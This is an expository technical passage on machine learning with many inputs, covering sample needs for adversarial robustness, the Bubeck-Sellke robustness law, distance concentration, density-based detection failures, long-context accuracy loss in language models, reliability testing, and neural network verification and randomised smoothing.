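Schmidt and colleagues let the noise in the data grow in proportion to the fourth root of *d*, the fastest rate at which one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. With 16 times as many inputs, the noise doubles to 12, and reducing the noise in the weights to 3 takes 16 examples instead of four. For a budget of ε, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as ε²√*d*.

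They also prove that no other learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√*d*/log *d* examples, the expected robust error is close to one half, the same as for a model that always gives the same answer. In the proof, the attacker estimates the class means from the training examples. When examples are scarce, the best estimates are so close to zero that the attacker can subtract each class's estimated mean from its cases within the budget. The training examples then give no way to tell the two classes apart.

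Whether robust accuracy needs extra data depends on the kind of input. If every value is exactly −1 or 1, rounding undoes any L-infinity change smaller than 1, so one example can be enough for robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a layer that thresholds them greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust training. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

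The shortage of data was clearest on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network classified every training image correctly, even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% when the images were unaltered but only 47% under attack.

Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into mistakes on unaltered inputs and answers that change under attack. Only the first requires labels to measure, so unlabelled images can help reduce the second.

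The square-root law describes one artificial task and doesn't predict how many photographs a network needs. More data may not close the gap between robust and ordinary models in accuracy on unaltered inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen it.

### How many weights does a smooth fit need?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect the number of inputs to the size of the model. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a model's output per unit of L2 change in its input. Their law concerns models that fit noisy training labels more closely than the noise level, which means that they have memorised some of the noise. With *n* examples, *d* input dimensions and *p* adjustable weights, the Lipschitz constant of such a model is, up to logarithmic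 factors, at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A model with *d* inputs generally needs only about *n* weights to fit *n* labels. To fit them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with *n* or *d*, it needs about *nd* weights.

The proof relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere. Such a function is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. A given function with Lipschitz constant *L* fits all *n* labels with probability at most about *e*<sup>−*nd*/*L*²</sup>. A model with *p* weights can represent roughly *e*<sup>*p*</sup> distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*², which rearranges to the law.

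About *nd* weights are also enough, because a model of that size can store every training input and place a smooth bump of the right height around each one.

For ImageNet, with about 14 million images, the prediction depends heavily on which dimension *d* stands for.

| Choice of dimension | *d* | Weights needed (*nd*) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Values per image | about 200,000 | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| Bubeck and Sellke's rough guess | a few thousand | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ |
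| Estimated intrinsic dimension | about 40 | 5.6 × 10⁸ |

Bubeck and Sellke chose a value well above the intrinsic dimension because the scale of the data also matters. In their theory, data on a 40-dimensional sphere of radius 0.1 behave like data on a 4,000-dimensional sphere of radius 1.

Robust ImageNet networks had between 10⁸ and 10⁹ weights at the time. They were thousands of times too small by the first estimate and roughly large enough by the last. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet simply because the networks are too small, but they call this highly speculative.

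An earlier experiment on MNIST provides a rough check of the prediction that a robust network for this dataset needs 10⁶ to 10⁷ weights. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about three million. The prediction is closer to these results than the old rule of one weight per example, which gives 60,000, but it covers a wide range.

The law gives a model size that is necessary for smoothness but doesn't guarantee it. It also concerns L2 changes and the fit to training data, whereas the MNIST experiment measured L-infinity robustness on test images. Stopping training before the model fits the noise can avoid the size requirement, but training a large network and then compressing it into a small one doesn't.

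Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke assume a limit on the size of the weights, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case they left open, without that limit. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers, among other cases, models with several outputs and data in which each example depends on the one before. Neither paper settles which dimension to use for photographs.

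### When all distances look alike

A nearest-neighbour classifier needs some training examples to be clearly closer to a new case than others. If cases are random points in a cube with sides of 1 and *d* dimensions, one for each input value, the squared distance between two of them averages *d*/6. Each input value adds an independent amount to the squared distance, so the variations partly cancel. The standard deviation is about 1.18/√*d* of the average, which is 84% for two input values, 12% for 100 and 2% for 3,072.

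With 10,000 random examples in a square with sides of length 1, the nearest one to the centre is typically about 0.005 away and the farthest about 0.7. In the equivalent cube with 3,072 dimensions, the nearest of 10,000 random examples is typically about 21.7 from a new point and the farthest about 23.5, only 8% farther.

In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) show that the distances to a point's nearest and farthest neighbors converge as dimensions are added, under much broader conditions than independence between inputs. In their experiments on real and synthetic data, the effect could appear with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

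Irrelevant inputs do the most damage. Suppose five measurements determine a diagnosis, and a hospital also records 1,000 unrelated values, with all values spread evenly from 0 to 1. A past patient who matches a new one exactly on the five useful measurements should be a better guide than a randomly chosen patient. But the unrelated values add so much random variation that, across all the inputs, the matching patient is closer to the new one than the random patient is only about 54% of the time. With ten unrelated values, the figure is about 82%.

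Inputs that help separate the classes have the opposite effect. Suppose the data form two clusters whose centres differ by 1 in every value, and each value has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the squared distances between pairs of points, with standard deviations after ±.

| Inputs | Same cluster | Different clusters |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4 ± 4 | 6 ± 6 |
| 100 | 200 ± 28 | 300 ± 40 |

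With two inputs, the distances overlap so much that they are little help in identifying a point's cluster. With 100 inputs, a point's nearest neighbour almost certainly comes from its own cluster, even though all the distances within a cluster are similar.

Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger argue in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases* that the case against nearest neighbours in high dimensions relies on overly restrictive assumptions. Real data also tend to have a low intrinsic dimension. If photographs vary in about 20 directions, the distances between them should vary about as much as those in a 20-dimensional cube, where the standard deviation is 26% of the average, rather than 2%. The number of columns in a table or pixels in an image is therefore a poor guide to whether distances are useful.

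### Why a high density doesn't make an input typical

Another way to recognise unfamiliar cases is to estimate the probability density of the training data and reject any case with a low density. This can fail badly when there are many inputs.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads. Yet nobody will ever see 1,000 heads in a row, while totals of about 600 heads are common because so many sequences produce them. A filter that rejected only improbable sequences would therefore accept the all-heads sequence.

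Continuous data behave the same way. If each of 3,072 values independently follows a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where every value is zero. But almost all inputs lie about 55 units away, because the region near that point has a tiny volume.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this kind of failure in generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data. They trained Glow, a model that can calculate an image's probability density exactly, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. The table gives the average number of bits per input value, and a lower number means a higher density.

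| Test images | Bits per value |
|---|---:|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| Images of a single constant colour | 0.589 |

The model gave the house numbers a much higher density than photographs like those it was trained on. The gap was 1.075 bits per value, which adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in each image, or a factor of 2³³⁰⁰ in density. Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, also gave the house numbers a higher density. Averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't help.

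Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to variance. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution. This also explains why a model trained on house numbers didn't prefer the photographs. When the researchers made images greyer, which reduces their variance, the density rose. Their mathematical analysis is approximate and covers a restricted version of Glow, but these experiments support it.

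Rejecting inputs with unusually high or unusually low density should catch many of the house numbers, but it would miss many CIFAR-10 images. A model trained on ImageNet gave those images only a modestly higher density than ImageNet images. Changing an image's contrast also changes its density, so an unfamiliar image could end up in the normal range.

Two other remedies that Nalisnick and colleagues mention are showing the model unfamiliar images during training and comparing the densities from several models trained with a different objective. The first depends on which unfamiliar images the developer thinks to include. Detectors based on large vision transformers don't need to model pixel density, but the experiments on enlarged CIFAR photographs showed that small deliberate changes to an image can fool them. No single test of unfamiliarity is therefore a safe basis for trusting a model's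 answers.

### Longer texts with the same question

A language model's context is the text it receives before it answers, and its context window is the longest context it can accept. Windows now range from about 200,000 tokens to more than a million, and the largest can hold all of *War and Peace*. But a model that can accept a long text may not answer questions about it reliably.

A longer text often comes with a harder task. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), models copied longer strings less accurately, but longer strings also have more symbols to get right. A model that copied each symbol with 99.9% accuracy, regardless of the string's length, would copy 200 symbols perfectly 82% of the time and 2,000 symbols only 14% of the time.

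Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, separated the two by keeping the question fixed. Each true-or-false question required two facts. For instance, one paragraph says that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, another says that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian. The researchers then added other text to create inputs of up to 3,000 tokens.

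The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68% on a task where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was usually higher when the two key paragraphs were next to each other. Text from books generally lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from other questions of the same kind, although the book text should have been easier to recognise as irrelevant.

Accuracy also fell when the added text was only copies of the two key paragraphs, which left no irrelevant text to search through. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better with these copies than with irrelevant text, so both length and irrelevance seem to reduce accuracy.

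Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models fail because they can't find the facts. They put the evidence at the start, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of padding in between. With 30,000 tokens of padding, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could recite the evidence and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

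A model that can recite a fact may not use it when solving a problem. A stricter experiment therefore masked the padding, so that the model could use only the evidence and the question. This version differed from the short one only in how far apart the evidence and the question were positioned. The table shows accuracy without padding and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama, none | Llama, 30,000 | Mistral, none | Mistral, 30,000 |
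|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adding three variables from a list | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing program code | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Du and colleagues connect these losses to training, in which some positions are more common than others. Distraction can't explain the losses. Distance doesn't fully explain them either, because accuracy also fell when the evidence came right before the question and blank space filled the start of the input.

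Both models were small, with about seven to eight billion weights. Larger commercial models lost less accuracy in a test that put blank space between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o still added the variables perfectly, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 87.8% to 80.8%. Gemini 2.0's score on those problems rose.

### Do newer models still lose accuracy?

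*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five recent reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models received 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, either alone or after a long passage of Shakespeare.

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
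| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

Every model lost accuracy and wrote less reasoning, but the size of the losses varied widely. On a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview stayed at 89.6%. In the two models examined more closely, the losses in mathematics were mostly on medium and hard problems.

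The models didn't seem to confuse the Shakespeare text with the problem. In a related model, Qwen3-32B, the reasoning shrank by only 12% before the first candidate answer but by 36% after it, because the model was checking its answers less.

To test whether irrelevant text makes a model stop reasoning sooner, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly complete reasoning and let the model continue. The model finished within 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text before the problem, and in 46% with 16,000 irrelevant tokens before it. With the added text, it also wrote "wait" less than half as often. The reasoning up to the cut was identical in both conditions, so the added text itself must have made the model stop sooner.

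### Finding a fact and reasoning with it

A model can fail on a long text because it misses a necessary fact or because it has the fact and draws the wrong conclusion. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) expresses this as

$$P(\text{correct})\approx P(\text{enough evidence})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{enough evidence}).$$

If a system finds the evidence for 90% of questions and answers 70% of those correctly, its accuracy is about 63%. Perfect search would raise this only to 70%, while perfect reasoning would raise it to 90%.

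Researchers can separate errors in finding evidence from errors in reasoning about it by giving a model only the relevant evidence. In *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long records, accuracy was 14.8% with the complete record and 54.2% with the right evidence in a structured form. *RECON* attributes this gap to the structured form, which improved the models' reasoning. Even when the models were given the right evidence, they failed on almost half of the questions, and their accuracy on questions about time constraints was only 33.3%.

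The share of errors caused by missing evidence depends on the test. In *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence*, failure to find the evidence caused 27.2% of the errors on one set of questions about past conversations and 3.2% on another. *MemTrace* (2026) examined 300 deliberately hard questions. A simple search tool found the evidence for 279 of them, but the system answered only 59 correctly. Better search could have helped with few of these failures, though the pattern might differ for easier questions.

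*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) reports a controlled test in which Qwen2.5-14B's main difficulty was locating the evidence. An automatic classifier attributed 36.0% of the model's results to this failure when it received the full text, and none when it received the evidence in compact form. On a different set of questions, such failures were rare even with the full text, at 0.5% to 1.5% across models.

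Difficult reasoning and long texts also tend to occur together, which can hide the effect of one of them. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logical proofs. When longer proofs came with longer texts, the researchers' statistical analysis linked nearly all of the decline in performance to text length. When they kept the text the same for proofs of every length, proof length and text length both had clear effects of similar size.

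One remedy is to shorten the text before the model reasons about it. Du and colleagues had a model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. On school mathematics problems padded with about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to four points on a separate test with real documents. The method works only if the recitation includes everything needed to solve the problem.

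In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) used frequent compaction for long tasks such as fixing software. Compaction replaces the accumulated history with a shorter version. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on tasks with many steps or very long inputs, and report little or no loss of accuracy when the context stayed short. Their short contexts were still about 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, far longer than the texts on which Levy and colleagues' models had failed.

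These results suggest that strong models rarely need the full text at every step, but they don't show that the full text would have made those models less accurate. Compaction also shortens the history, which may remove a detail the model needs later.

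## What can be tested or proved about a model with many inputs?

People can check a model by running it on a sample of cases, or by proving that it meets a requirement for every case in some set. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) calls these test-based verification and formal verification. A large number of inputs can make a proof infeasible, but it doesn't change how many random tests are needed to support a reliability claim.

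### How many tests does a reliability claim need?

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of cases as they occur in use. If testers draw *n* independent cases from the operational profile, the model passes them all with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, the testers need enough cases that a model this bad would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

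$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing that a model's failure probability is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, it takes about 47,400 tests in total. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so the required number of tests is the same for a credit model with 20 inputs and an image classifier with 150,528.

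The target failure rate matters far more. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at about one per billion flight hours. Supporting that rate by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

The standard ISO 26262, *Road Vehicles – Functional Safety* (2018), sets a target of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours at its highest safety level. This target covers random hardware faults, such as a broken circuit. The standard sets no equivalent rate for wrong answers from a learned model.

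Medicine has no general failure rate either. US regulators often ask whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In other cases they judge a device by its own trial. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a system for finding diabetic eye disease. The system had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. A few hundred patients are enough to test targets like these.

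The aviation and road targets apply to complete systems or functions, of which a model is only one component. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses fault-tree analysis to work out how reliable each component has to be. A fault tree traces how component failures combine into an accident. In the paper's example, an underwater robot misclassifies an object and then gets too close to it.

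If a check catches 999 of every 1,000 such mistakes, the model can fail 1,000 times as often for the same accident rate. This holds only if the check and the model fail independently. A second camera would help much less if the same murky water could obscure the view of both cameras.

### Why the profile is the weak point

The 3/*p* rule applies only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose a pedestrian detector passes 30,000 tests, of which 1% are night scenes. Those 300 night scenes support only the claim that the detector fails on fewer than 1% of night scenes. If 20% of real driving is at night, the overall failure probability could be 0.2%, 20 times the 0.01% that the tests appeared to support.

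More tests from the same source don't correct this mismatch. A model can pass any number of tests on slides from the hospitals in its training data and still fail on slides from a new hospital, as *WILDS* showed in its study of distribution shifts.

The tests also have to be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 in an hour, but consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than 36,000 separate scenes. And if developers retrain the model, the old results may no longer apply.

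### Covering the input space

Testers could try to avoid depending on the profile by covering every kind of input. For example, they could divide the range of each input into ten parts and test one case from each combination. This takes 10⁵ (100,000) tests for a model with five inputs, which is feasible, but 10⁷⁸⁴ for a model whose input is a 784-pixel image of a digit. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images, far too many to test.

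Almost none of these images would look like digits, so most of the effort would go to inputs that never occur. Random testing avoids this problem because it estimates how often the model fails in use, without finding every failure.

### Estimating reliability cell by cell

Dong and colleagues combine the two ideas. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often the model fails in each one, and weight the results by how often inputs from that cell occur:

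$$\lambda=\sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

Here λ is the probability that the model misclassifies a random input, λ<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that it misclassifies an input in cell *i*, and Op<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that an input falls in that cell. If one cell receives 90% of inputs and the model misclassifies 0.1% of those, and another cell receives the other 10% and the model misclassifies 5% of those, λ is 0.59%.

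Their simplest example has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Find the shortest distance between two data points with different labels. In the example it is 0.004013. Make the cells slightly smaller, with sides of 0.004, so that each should contain only one correct label. This gives 250 × 250 cells.
2. Estimate how often each cell occurs by fitting a smooth density to the data.
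3. Pick random points in each cell and count how many the model gets wrong. The correct label comes from the data points in the cell. If the cell has none, the model's own majority answer serves as the correct label. If a cell contains points with different labels, set its failure probability to 1.
4. Add up the weighted results and calculate the uncertainty from sampling.

The table gives the results for this example and two other artificial datasets.

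| Dataset | Cells | Error on test data | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimated failure probability | 97.5% upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the first example, weighting raises the estimate from 0.298% to 0.489% because inputs are most common near the decision boundary, where the model makes most of its mistakes.

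The estimates are well below the error on test data, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues take the low failure rates within cells as a sign that the models are robust. But they assume that the dataset represents the inputs the models will receive in use. If it does, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, so a gap this large suggests a problem with the method or an unlucky test set.

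One likely cause is that, if the model gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the method takes that answer as correct and records no failures. The smooth density may also move weight from the crowded region near the boundary to safer cells. The narrow upper limits don't reflect either problem, because they cover only the uncertainty within the method's assumptions.

### The reduced representation for images

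The pixel space of images cannot be divided into cells, so Dong and colleagues estimate the profile in a much smaller space. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. It reduces each MNIST digit from 784 values to 8 and each CIFAR-10 photograph from 3,072 to 16. They then fit the density to these compressed values.

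They then reconstruct the images and surround each with a small region of pixel space. They estimate how often the classifier fails in each of a random sample of these regions and take the weighted average of the estimates. Each region took 0.43 seconds for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10, so 10,000 CIFAR-10 regions would take about 19 hours.

Models can rank differently by estimated failure probability than by test error. Adversarial training nearly doubled the CIFAR-10 network's test error, from 8.54% to 16.28%, but lowered its estimated failure probability because the network made fewer mistakes on inputs close to each image.

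Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater robot that recognises objects such as pipes and gas tanks. Each image has 196,608 values, which the autoencoder reduced to 8. Adversarial training lowered the robot's average precision, a score for detecting objects correctly, from 91.7% to 85.4% on test images, but raised its estimated reliability. Adversarial training lowered average precision more for a ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, from 98.8% to 80.1%, and the estimates suggested that this loss could outweigh the gain in robustness.

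These estimates depend heavily on which details the autoencoder keeps. It blurs the background, which Dong and colleagues regard as less important. If a classifier relies on the background, as wildlife models can, the blurring could hide the conditions that make it fail. The method also spreads its test points evenly through each region, which amounts to adding random noise to every pixel, whereas real changes in light or water affect many pixels together.

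### Proving a property by splitting cases

A proof that covers every input that could occur does not need a profile. Such a proof is difficult for a ReLU network because each unit can either output zero or pass its value on. Once a program fixes which of the two each unit does, the network is linear, and standard methods can find its lowest score exactly.

A simple example is a network with one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and two hidden units that compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). Its score is 1.5 minus both outputs and must stay above zero. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so treating the units separately gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the score, which doesn't show whether the network meets the requirement.

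Splitting the problem at *x* = 0 gives two cases that together prove the requirement. For positive *x*, the second unit is off and the score is 1.5 − *x*, which is at least 0.5. For negative *x*, the first unit is off and the score is 1.5 + *x*, which is also at least 0.5.

A verification program is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. In the worst case, it must check 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases for *n* units that could each be on or off. Good programs avoid most of these cases by first showing that many units can't switch within the allowed inputs, and by discarding any group of cases whose lowest possible score is high enough.

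In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Their program splits a unit into cases only when it has to. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. One requirement is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict.

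This kind of proof covers a whole range of distances and speeds. Proofs for image classifiers usually cover only small changes to one photograph, because nobody can define the set of all images that show a cat.

### What verification programs can now do

The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some didn't finish. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the requirement in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

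The table compares this benchmark with four others. A case counts as solved if a program either proves the requirement or finds a counterexample.

| Task | Inputs | Weights per network | Cases | Solved by the best program |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Generated road images | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 95.2% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% |
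| Digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |

The percentages don't rank the tasks by difficulty, because the time limits differ and the organisers of some benchmarks removed easy cases. The CIFAR-100 set, for example, leaves out images that a simple method could verify.

One set of results covers complete test sets and is more informative. Kaulen trained networks specifically to make proofs easier, then ran a leading verification program on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classified correctly and for which the program proved that no allowed change could alter the answer. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

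| L-infinity budget | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but this may be due to the time limit. If every undecided image were safe, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard network 72.6%.

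The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255. That is about twice the highest certified accuracy at that perturbation size (35.49%), but the RobustBench figure is not guaranteed by a proof. The network's accuracy on unaltered images is 93.68%, compared with about 57% for the two networks certified at 8/255. Obtaining a proof therefore means accepting much lower accuracy.

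Certified accuracy is also partly a statistical result. Each proof covers one test image and the images close to it, so certified accuracy can predict the share of new images that will be safe only if the test images represent the images the model will receive in use.

Verification programs can be wrong. The 2026 competition recorded 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for one program and 58 for another. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, and the second-placed program, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. These counts can miss errors, because a false proof stays hidden until someone finds a counterexample. The organisers want programs to eventually supply proofs that others can check.

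### Does the cost grow with inputs or with neurons?

A program can split either the range of an input or the state of a neuron. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Splitting neurons avoids this growth, but the amount of computation can double with each neuron that could be on or off. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

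The generated road images show how much a small number of inputs helps. Some of those networks have 68 million weights, about 5,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, yet the best programs solved 20 of the 21 cases. In the CIFAR-10 results, where the number of inputs was fixed, adding neurons by widening the network more than doubled the share of undecided images at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255. The difficulty of verifying a network therefore doesn't depend on its size alone.

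What can be tested or proved about a model depends on the number of inputs that can vary, rather than the total number. The networks for aircraft parts have 400 to 800 inputs, but only 2 to 16 of them can vary in the robustness cases.

Engineers can use this to make image problems smaller. In one benchmark, an image generator feeds pictures to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that control the surroundings. A proof then covers every picture the generator can produce from the allowed inputs, but not real pictures it can't produce, such as one with an unexpected vehicle on the taxiway.

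### Proofs for other model families

For a linear model, the distance to the decision boundary has an exact formula, so a computer can verify thousands of inputs almost instantly. A single decision tree is also easy to verify, because a program only has to measure the distance to each leaf that gives a different answer.

For a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, it is simple to calculate a distance that a point can move with its prediction guaranteed to stay correct. The calculation takes the closest training example with the correct label and finds how far the point can move before each example with another label becomes closer. The prediction stays correct for any move smaller than the shortest of these distances. The true limit may be larger, if other correctly labelled examples are closer to the moved point. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of examples times the number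 of inputs.

Tree ensembles are hard to verify in general, as Kantchelian and colleagues proved, because the trees share inputs. Suppose one tree tests whether an applicant's income is above 30,000 and another whether it is above 30,500. An attacker who can change an income of 30,250 by up to 400 can lower it past the first threshold or raise it past the second, but can't do both at once. A program therefore can't find the ensemble's worst result by adding up the worst result for each tree.

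Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, avoid this conflict by building a large-spread ensemble, in which thresholds on the same input in different trees are more than twice the attack budget apart. In the example, that means more than 800 apart. An attacker who changes an applicant's value for one input can then cross thresholds on that input in at most one tree, and so never has to choose between trees. For an L-infinity attack, a program can therefore find the worst reachable leaf in each tree and combine the results.

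This makes verification fast however many inputs there are. Calzavara and colleagues report that verification took seconds and that the restricted ensembles were more robust than ordinary ones but somewhat less accurate on unaltered data. The thresholds are spaced for a particular attacker's budget, so if that budget doubles, they may no longer be far enough apart.

### Guarantees from random noise

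Complete verification is too slow for very large image networks. Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee for networks of any size. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove how far an attacker can move the image without changing this answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the normal noise on each value, and let *p* be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. If *p* is above one half, the answer can't change within an L2 distance of

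$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.977, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2, so the radius is 1.

The proof works for any network because changing the image only shifts the distribution of its noisy copies. A shift of length *r* can lower the probability of the most common answer to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ). This bound equals one half when *r* = *R*.

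Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the program estimates a lower limit from samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same answer, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed 3.8σ. Because the method relies on samples, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong and each image takes many runs of the network.

On ImageNet test images, Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49% within an L2 distance of 0.5, and 37% within a distance of 1. These figures count only correct answers.

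### How the guarantee shrinks with dimension

The radius limits the total (Euclidean) length of a change to an image. For an image with *d* values, a radius of *R* guarantees safety from L-infinity changes only up to *R*/√*d*. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 therefore covers L-infinity changes of only up to 1/√*d*.

| Image | Values | L-infinity guarantee from a radius of 1 | Radius needed for 8/255 |
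|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4.6/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.66/255 | 12.2 |

For ImageNet, a radius of 1 is too small to cover a change of one brightness step in every value. To reach 12.2 with 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel. For CIFAR-10, a σ of 0.46 would be enough.

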